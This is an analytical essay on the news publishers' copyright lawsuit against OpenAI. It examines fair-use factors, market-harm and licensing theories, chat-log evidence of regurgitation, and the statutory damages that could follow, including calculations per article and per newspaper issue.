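Factual summaries matter much more to the other factors. OpenAI tells Stein he has already rejected the claim that its models infringe articles by summarising their facts. It quotes his April 2025 holding that two works are not substantially similar if all they share is "general or underlying facts and ideas". OpenAI slightly overstates the ruling, because Stein was considering the examples in the Center for Investigative Reporting's complaint. He also decided only whether those summaries infringed, not whether ChatGPT had lawfully copied the articles behind them.

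Six months later he refused to dismiss the book authors' claims over ChatGPT's answers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on two answers about novels by George R.R. Martin. OpenAI had compared the authors' examples to the news summaries, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). The different results make sense because a summary of a novel repeats a plot and characters that the novelist invented, while no reporter owns the events in a news story.

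A news summary can infringe copyright if it stays too close to the original. OpenAI cites *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999) for the rule that copyright does not protect facts, but the defendant in that case, which sold English abstracts of Japanese business articles, mostly lost. The Second Circuit held that most of the abstracts at issue infringed because they were close to direct translations and followed the structure of the originals. Abstracts that arranged the same facts differently did not infringe.

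A search for matching words would have found none of those infringing abstracts, because they were in another language. ChatGPT could similarly reword an article point by point without adding to the count of 24. The number of answers in the sample that do this does not appear to be in any public filing. If there are many, OpenAI's low count omits a lot of copying of a kind that the Second Circuit has held to be infringement.

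### Comparing 4.4% with 16%

The third factor is the amount taken. OpenAI says copying whole articles was reasonable for training, and both California judges accepted the same argument about books. OpenAI also compares its models' output with the text extracted in the Google case, which Google won. The publishers' experts got the models to reproduce an average of under 4.4% of each affected article, while the plaintiffs' experts in the Google case extracted 16%.

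In some ways the comparison understates OpenAI's case:

- The 4.4% covers only articles that the models partly repeated, which were less than 2.6% of those publishers' articles. Averaged over all of them, the figure falls to about 0.1%.
- Sixteen per cent of a 100,000-word book is 16,000 words, whereas 4.4% of an 800-word article is about 35.
- The publishers' experts used models that the public cannot use, while the researchers in the Google case used the ordinary public service.

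But the 16% was the largest share of a book that the researchers could get, while the 4.4% is an average and could include a few articles that came out almost whole. If one affected article in 100 did, that would add only about one percentage point to the average. Yet if 157,000 Times articles were affected, which is consistent with the 2.6%, about 1,570 of them would be available nearly complete.

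Google also blocked one snippet on each page and one page in every ten, so about a fifth of each book stayed hidden however long anyone searched. The snippets were scattered, and each was about an eighth of a page. OpenAI's filter and refusals make copying less likely but set no such limit, and a language model can produce a long unbroken passage. The authors' expert got 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*, which no one could have read in Google's snippets.

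Google showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where one snippet might be all a reader needed. A short excerpt from a news article could also be enough, since the first two sentences often contain the main point. OpenAI would answer that the main point is a fact, which it is free to repeat in its own words.

The court approved Google's snippets because they were such a slow and frustrating way to read a book that few people would use them in place of one. It did not treat 16% as a safe limit. The logs show what ordinary users received, so they are better evidence than either percentage of whether people would use ChatGPT's output in place of the original. The longest match OpenAI reports from the logs is 43 words, which supports its conclusion better than the comparison with Google does.

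### What counts as harm to the market

The two sides disagree most about the fourth factor, the effect on the market. OpenAI says harm counts only if people use copied wording in place of the original. The publishers say harm also counts if a company copies their articles to build a product that competes with them, even if the product writes everything in new words.

In the Google case, the Second Circuit imagined a student who wants to know when President Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A snippet from a biography gives the year, 1921, so the student no longer needs the book. The author may have lost a sale, but the court said this kind of loss generally does not count because the student took only a fact, which the author does not own. Someone who learns from ChatGPT how the Denver school board voted, without opening The Denver Post's report, has also taken only facts.

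If Stein applies that reasoning to ChatGPT, factual summaries will not count as market harm, no matter how many the logs contain. OpenAI makes this argument about both training and Browse, and says that even widespread use of facts would make no difference. It also cites a 2004 decision in which the Second Circuit said the relevant effect is that of using the plaintiffs' expression, not that of the defendants' work as a whole.

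The publishers rely on Chhabria's opinion in *Kadrey*. He thought AI companies could harm authors by training on their books and then enabling people to flood the market with competing ones, even if the new books did not resemble any particular original. This theory is known as market dilution. Meta won because the authors had offered almost no evidence of such harm, so Chhabria did not need the theory to decide the case. According to PPC Land, the publishers quote his suggestion that news may be especially vulnerable to this kind of competition.

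Alsup had taken the opposite view in *Bartz*, comparing the authors' complaint to one about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria replied that no schoolchild could be used to produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time.

The Department of Justice sides with Alsup. It points out that Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and says that on Chhabria's logic she would have owed him something every time she published. It adds that Chhabria acknowledged dilution had never made a difference in a case before. The US Copyright Office appeared to endorse a theory like Chhabria's in a May 2025 report, but the Department says the report's reasoning was thin and the court owes it no deference.

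The Didion comparison is only partly convincing, because one writer learning from another cannot affect the market as much as software that anyone can use to write articles. But the publishers have to explain why competition should count as harm when the competing text copies nothing that copyright protects. Second Circuit precedents favour OpenAI on this point, although none of them involved a product that could write competing works.

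More data about ChatGPT's answers cannot settle the disagreement over which answers count toward the harm. If the logs contained 100,000 accurate news summaries in new wording, they would add nothing to the harm on OpenAI's view, while on the publishers' view each might represent a lost reader.

The publishers also apply the dilution theory to AI-written local news sites. Bloomberg Law's *Newspapers Demand OpenAI Disclose ChatGPT Use For ‘Pink Slime’* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI disclose how its models help such sites.

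### Licensing markets

The publishers also say they lost the chance to sell their articles to AI companies. The New York Times spent months negotiating with OpenAI and Microsoft before it sued. According to its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026), the Times had already agreed terms with Google, Meta and Apple for news products. PPC Land reports that the Times has sued three AI companies and licensed a fourth.

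Courts treat these lost fees cautiously because the argument can become circular. A copier owes a fee only if the law requires permission, which is what the court has to decide. The Second Circuit therefore counts lost fees only in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), it refused to count the fees a publisher had not paid for reproducing concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead, because that use was transformative.

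Judges have disagreed about whether lost fees for AI training count as market harm. Alsup and Chhabria, both in California, said they do not. Sag notes that the trial judge in the Ross case did count harm to a market for legal AI training data. If Stein finds training highly transformative, he will probably follow Alsup and Chhabria on this point.

The publishers have a better chance with grounding, since TVEyes lost partly over licence fees even though its service was somewhat transformative. The Department of Justice says that publishers have sold developers special access to live and paywalled content and could continue to do so even if training is fair use. The department meant this as reassurance, but its statement also supports the publishers' claim that a market for live news exists. Logs showing that ChatGPT often fetched their latest articles would help them prove demand in that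 market, while a count of copied passages would not.

The government's larger objection to licensing is that only the biggest technology companies could afford the fees, most of which would go to established media companies. That may be right, but it is mainly a policy argument. It is also awkward for OpenAI and Microsoft, which are among the companies best able to pay.

### Who has to prove the harm

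In the Second Circuit, the defendant has to prove fair use, including the absence of market harm. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), a nonprofit library that lent scanned books offered expert evidence that it had not hurt sales. The publishers had no data of their own, but they won because free copies of whole books plainly replaced the paid ones.

The news publishers' failure to produce their own web traffic study is therefore less damaging than OpenAI suggests. They still face a harder task than the book publishers did, because a chatbot's answer replaces a news article less obviously than a scanned book replaces the same book. Kint (2026) runs Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body that supports the plaintiffs, and argues in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it* that growth in the Times's total traffic cannot prove that each use of its articles was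 harmless. That argument is sound for total traffic, but OpenAI has also offered a study of individual users.

Gaps in the logs hurt whichever side has the burden of proof. If OpenAI has to show that Browse caused no harm, a sample with too few grounded conversations to reveal harm does little to help it, so OpenAI has a reason to defend the sample's quality.

Stein may not be able to resolve all of this without a trial. The Supreme Court held in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that judges make the final decision on fair use, but that juries can settle the disputed facts it depends on. One such fact is how often ChatGPT relied on the publishers' articles. Whether a factual summary can count as market harm is a question of law, so Stein can answer it now.

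### The outside briefs

The 56 briefs that Stein accepted in November divide mostly by economic interest. According to Hendrix, the plaintiffs' supporters include the economist Joseph Stiglitz and groups representing newspapers, book publishers, music companies, actors and screenwriters. Technology trade groups, the investment firm Khosla Ventures and the AI image company Midjourney support the companies. Library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also support them, though their commercial reasons for doing so are less obvious.

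On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings that support fair use, including the government's. Rijo notes that OpenAI left out the Wikimedia Foundation's brief and those supporting the news plaintiffs. One of the 20 came from the law professor Matthew Sag, whom Hendrix lists as supporting neither side. Sag says on his website that he broadly agrees with the government, though not on every point. He has long argued that copying a work is fair if it does not communicate the author's expression to anyone. On that principle, the rarity of regurgitation is an important part of OpenAI's defence.

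The government's filing carries no special legal authority. Sag describes it as equivalent to an outside brief that needs no permission from the court. It is narrower than OpenAI's motion because the government defends training as fair use but does not argue the same for grounding. The government accepts that an answer might not be transformative if it reconstructs and distributes a copyrighted work.

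The Wikimedia Foundation also accepts training as fair use, but it goes further than the government in saying that reproducing fetched pages in answers is probably not fair. This fits the Second Circuit's cases fairly well, since Google won when it showed users little of what it had copied and TVEyes lost when it gave them the content itself. Under this view, OpenAI would be free to train its models, but its defense of Browse would depend on what appears in the answers.

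How much OpenAI would lose under Wikimedia's approach depends on how often ChatGPT reproduces the pages it fetches. The approach would affect few grounded answers if they contain only facts and an occasional phrase, but if many follow a single article closely, OpenAI might have to redesign Browse or pay for licences. The experts would need to compare each grounded answer with the pages ChatGPT fetched for it, even when the two share few exact words. The public filings contain no such comparison.

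## What the log evidence means for damages

If Stein or a jury rejects fair use for any of the copying, the publishers can seek damages. The New York Times claims "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages" in its 2026 complaint. OpenAI says the newspaper wants an "undeserved payday". The copied passages found in the logs could support only a small part of that sum, but the logs may also affect how much OpenAI would owe for each article.

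### Actual losses or statutory damages

The U.S. Code's *§ 504. Remedies for infringement* (2025) lets a copyright owner recover either its actual loss plus the infringer's profits from the infringement, or statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The owner can choose at any time before final judgment, so the publishers can wait to see how strong their evidence is.

The Second Circuit held in *On Davis v. The Gap* (2001) that actual loss can include a licence fee the infringer should have paid. A lost licence fee is probably a better basis for the publishers than lost readers, because the logs contain little evidence of where users would otherwise have gone and the publishers' experts produced no traffic study of their own. The Times says it already earns millions of dollars a year from licences for commercial use.

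To claim OpenAI's profits, the publishers would only have to prove its gross revenue, under the same section of the U.S. Code. OpenAI would then have to prove its costs and how much it earned for reasons other than the copied articles. The low match count would help it prove the second. According to the Times's complaint, OpenAI was on pace in August 2023 to earn more than $1 billion over the following year. If $1 billion were divided equally among all conversations, those with a word-for-word match would account for about $1,200 at the rate OpenAI's expert found. The publishers could reply that training on their articles improved every conversation, but they would need a way to measure the improvement.

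Statutory damages avoid most of these problems. The U.S. Code sets them at $750 to $30,000 per work, "as the court considers just", and the maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves wilful infringement. Either side can ask for a jury to set the amount, under the Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television*.

An infringer owes one award per work for all the infringements in the case, so the publishers would get a single award for an article whether ChatGPT repeated it once or to 1,000 people. They also would not get a second award from OpenAI if it trained on an article and later fetched it.

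### Registration

Many infringed articles may not qualify for statutory damages. The U.S. Code's *§ 412. Registration as prerequisite to certain remedies for infringement* generally requires the owner of a published work to have registered it before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Otherwise the owner can recover actual damages and the infringer's profits, but not statutory damages or legal fees.

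The three-month grace period for registration matters for grounding, because ChatGPT can fetch a story hours after it appears, before any newspaper could have registered it. The grace period helps publishers less with training. If OpenAI collected a 2015 article in 2019 and the publisher registered it in 2022, the publisher could not claim statutory damages for that copy.

A 2024 chat log in which ChatGPT repeated the same article might not make statutory damages available. In *Troll Co. v. Uneeda Doll Co.* (2007), the Second Circuit refused statutory damages for infringement after registration if that infringement continued a series of acts that began before registration. The publishers could argue that training a model and answering a user are separate acts, not one series.

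The Times says it owns more than 10 million registered works, and it asserts 6,030,928 articles in this case. The 10 million figure does not show when the Times registered each work, and no one appears to have publicly reported how many articles qualify across the publishers as a group.

### One article or one newspaper

For statutory damages, all the parts of a compilation count as one work. A newspaper issue is a compilation of articles, so OpenAI could argue that it owes only one award per issue. PPC Land reports that the publishers have asked Stein to rule that damages should be calculated per article instead.

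The Times's articles in the case date from 1928 to 2024, a period in which the paper published about 35,000 daily issues. At $750 each, OpenAI would owe about $26 million for 35,000 issues, but $4.5 billion for the 6,030,928 articles.

The publishers can cite *WB Music v. RTV Communications*, a Second Circuit case about seven CDs containing 13 copyrighted songs. RTV had compiled the songs itself, and the court allowed a separate award for each song (Mondaq, 2006). OpenAI likewise assembled its own training datasets from individual web pages.

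OpenAI has a better precedent in *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010). The Second Circuit gave two songwriters one award per album because they had released their music as albums, even though the defendants had also sold the songs individually. In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), the same court allowed an award per song where the record companies had sold the songs separately.

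These cases favour the publishers on articles that first appeared on their own web pages. But the Times launched its website in 1996, and two-thirds of its articles in the case appeared before 1981, when readers bought them as part of a newspaper. The Times has since put much of its archive online as individual articles, which may be enough to bring the older ones under the *EMI* decision.

### From $10.2 million to $8.1 billion

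The table multiplies the statutory amounts by three possible numbers of articles. The results are not forecasts, and they assume that every article qualifies for its own award.

| Articles infringed | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 (one for each alleged match in the logs) | $51,000 | $2.04 million | $10.2 million |
| 6.3 million (those used in training, by OpenAI's account of the publishers' evidence) | $4.7 billion | $189 billion | $945 billion |
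| 10.8 million (all the asserted works) | $8.1 billion | $324 billion | $1.62 trillion |

If all 10.8 million articles qualified, the minimum damages would be $8.1 billion, more than five times the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a case over books. If only the 68 alleged matches counted, the maximum would be $10.2 million, even if every infringement was wilful.

The $10.2 million is probably too high for those matches, because several may come from the same article and some may be too short to infringe. A court is also unlikely to award the hundreds of billions of dollars at the other end of the table, and a judge can reduce an award so disproportionate that it violates the Constitution. But the $750 minimum leaves a court much less room to reduce the total if it finds that OpenAI infringed millions of registered articles by training on them.

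Matches in chat logs could not plausibly produce damages of $8.1 billion. At the maximum of $150,000 per article, the publishers would need matches to 54,000 different articles. The experts reported 68 matches in 108 million conversations. At that rate, the publishers would have to search about 86 billion conversations, even if no article appeared twice.

Extrapolating from the sample's match rate suggests that ChatGPT has repeated the publishers' articles tens of thousands of times, but it does not identify which articles, and the publishers must show that they own and registered each work for which they claim an award. They also cannot collect damages on the theory that OpenAI materially contributed to users' infringement, because Stein dismissed those claims with prejudice in August 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

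### How the logs could still move the total

The logs could matter more for grounding, particularly if Stein finds that training is fair use but Browse is not. The publishers could receive a separate damages award for each different article that ChatGPT unlawfully copied from the web, whether or not any of the article's text reached the user. If they identified 10,000 qualifying articles, damages would range from $7.5 million to $1.5 billion.

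The publishers would still need a list of the articles ChatGPT fetched. The court could grant their request for a finding of "substantial and systematic" grounding as a sanction, but that finding would not identify the articles. The publishers might be able to identify some from unredacted page addresses in the logs or from their own server records.

If training was unlawful, the logs could instead affect the damages awarded per article. The factors the Second Circuit listed in *Bryant* include the infringer's state of mind, its savings and profits, the owner's lost revenue, deterrence, and the infringer's cooperation in providing evidence of the material's value. If the logs contain few word-for-word matches, that would support an award near the minimum, because it would suggest that ChatGPT rarely gave readers the articles themselves.

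Raising the amount per article from $750 to $1,000 would add about $1.6 billion across 6.3 million articles, more than 150 times the maximum for the 68 matches. The publishers could cite their reporting costs to justify a higher figure. PPC Land reports that the Times spends close to $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, or about $4,000 each, but a licence to use a work normally costs far less than producing it.

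OpenAI's handling of the logs could also increase the damages. The publishers have asked the court to tell jurors that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations. If it does, jurors may be less inclined to award the minimum damages.

### Whether OpenAI acted wilfully

The publishers have to prove wilfulness, which in the Second Circuit means showing that the infringer knew its conduct was infringing or recklessly disregarded that possibility. Proof that OpenAI knew it was copying articles is not enough, because it would have known that even if it sincerely believed the copying was fair use.

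The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI ran searches under Project Giraffe before any of them sued. Those searches could show that OpenAI knew its models were repeating particular articles. If OpenAI then kept offering those models without fixing the problem, the publishers would have a good argument that it was reckless about those articles.

The date of a conversation also affects how strongly a match suggests recklessness. A match from December 2022 could have taken OpenAI by surprise, but by early 2024 the Times had sued over this kind of copying. Even after the suit, a match is weak evidence of recklessness if OpenAI's filter was running and missed the passage.

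The publishers may never get some of the relevant evidence. They asked the court to make OpenAI hand over, or at least list, its evaluations and related analyses from after the lawsuits began. The court refused but left them free to ask again.

OpenAI says it has developed safeguards against regurgitation and trains its models to refuse requests for word-for-word copies of old news articles. This would be a strong defence against a claim of wilful infringement if OpenAI promptly fixed the problems its searches found. It would be much weaker if the redacted results show that OpenAI found many articles its models were likely to repeat and did nothing about most of them.

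OpenAI can also argue that it reasonably believed training was legal. Two California judges and the Department of Justice have since accepted that AI training can be fair use, which makes that belief look reasonable even though their views came after most of the copying. The publishers' better evidence of wilful infringement in training concerns how OpenAI obtained articles, which chat logs would not reveal. One example is the alleged message to Brockman about getting past the Times's paywall.

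### The claim over copyright notices

The publishers separately claim that OpenAI removed copyright management information, such as bylines and copyright notices, while preparing articles for training. Under the U.S. Code, they could again choose either actual damages and profits or statutory damages, which for this claim range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. The registration rule in § 412 does not apply to these damages, so the claim could be valuable for articles that a publisher registered late or not at all.

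PayAuthors reports the publishers' allegation that OpenAI's software removed copyright notices from over 99% of the articles at issue. If that rate held for the 6.3 million used in training, and each removal counted as one violation, the minimum damages would be about $15.6 billion. This calculation doesn't predict the award either. OpenAI could argue that running one program over millions of pages was a single violation, for which the maximum damages would be $25,000.

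Courts have disagreed about whether such a removal harms a publisher enough to let it sue. In November 2024, another judge in Manhattan dismissed a similar case against OpenAI by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet because they had not shown concrete harm. Stein disagreed in his 2025 opinion for the Southern District of New York and let the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting proceed. He found the Times's removal claim inadequate, but the newspaper included one in its 2026 complaint, and OpenAI moved for judgment on it in September.

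The publishers must prove that OpenAI removed the information intentionally and had reason to know that this would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" infringement. OpenAI's broadest defence is that the removal helped it train models, and that training is fair use and therefore not infringement. Chhabria accepted this reasoning in the Meta case. If Stein does too, a ruling that training is fair use would defeat most of the claim.

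OpenAI also denies that it meant to remove anything. It says its software picked out the main block of readable text from the thousands of lines of code in a web page and left out the rest. It relies on *McGucken v. Shutterstock*, a 2026 Second Circuit decision in which a photographer sued a website that stripped hidden data from every uploaded image. The photographer lost because the site did this mainly to avoid viruses and protect personal information. The publishers could reply that a copyright notice is also readable text, so the need for readable text does not explain why OpenAI left it out. But that would not prove that OpenAI meant to remove it.

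The logs are most directly relevant to concealment. The publishers argue that a model trained on articles with their copyright notices would have repeated the notices along with the text, showing users who owned it. OpenAI says the publishers' experts ran no experiment to test this. The experts could have trained two small models on the same articles, one with the notices and one without, and compared what each repeated.

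OpenAI relies on its expert's finding that the source would have been obvious in 63 of the 68 alleged matches, which it says nobody has rebutted. That finding makes the concealment theory look weak for those conversations, since removing a notice hardly hides the source from someone who already knows it.

But the legal test is what OpenAI had reason to know when it removed the copyright notices, not what users could tell from their conversations years later. The low number of matches helps OpenAI here as well, because if its models seldom repeated articles, it had less reason to expect that removing the notices would conceal infringement. However, OpenAI was already removing repeated passages from its training data by 2019, so it knew by then that models could memorise text.

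The Times also alleges that removing the notices hid the infringement in the models themselves, not just in their answers. The 63 conversations do not address that allegation, because a user can recognise a quoted article without knowing whether OpenAI trained on it.
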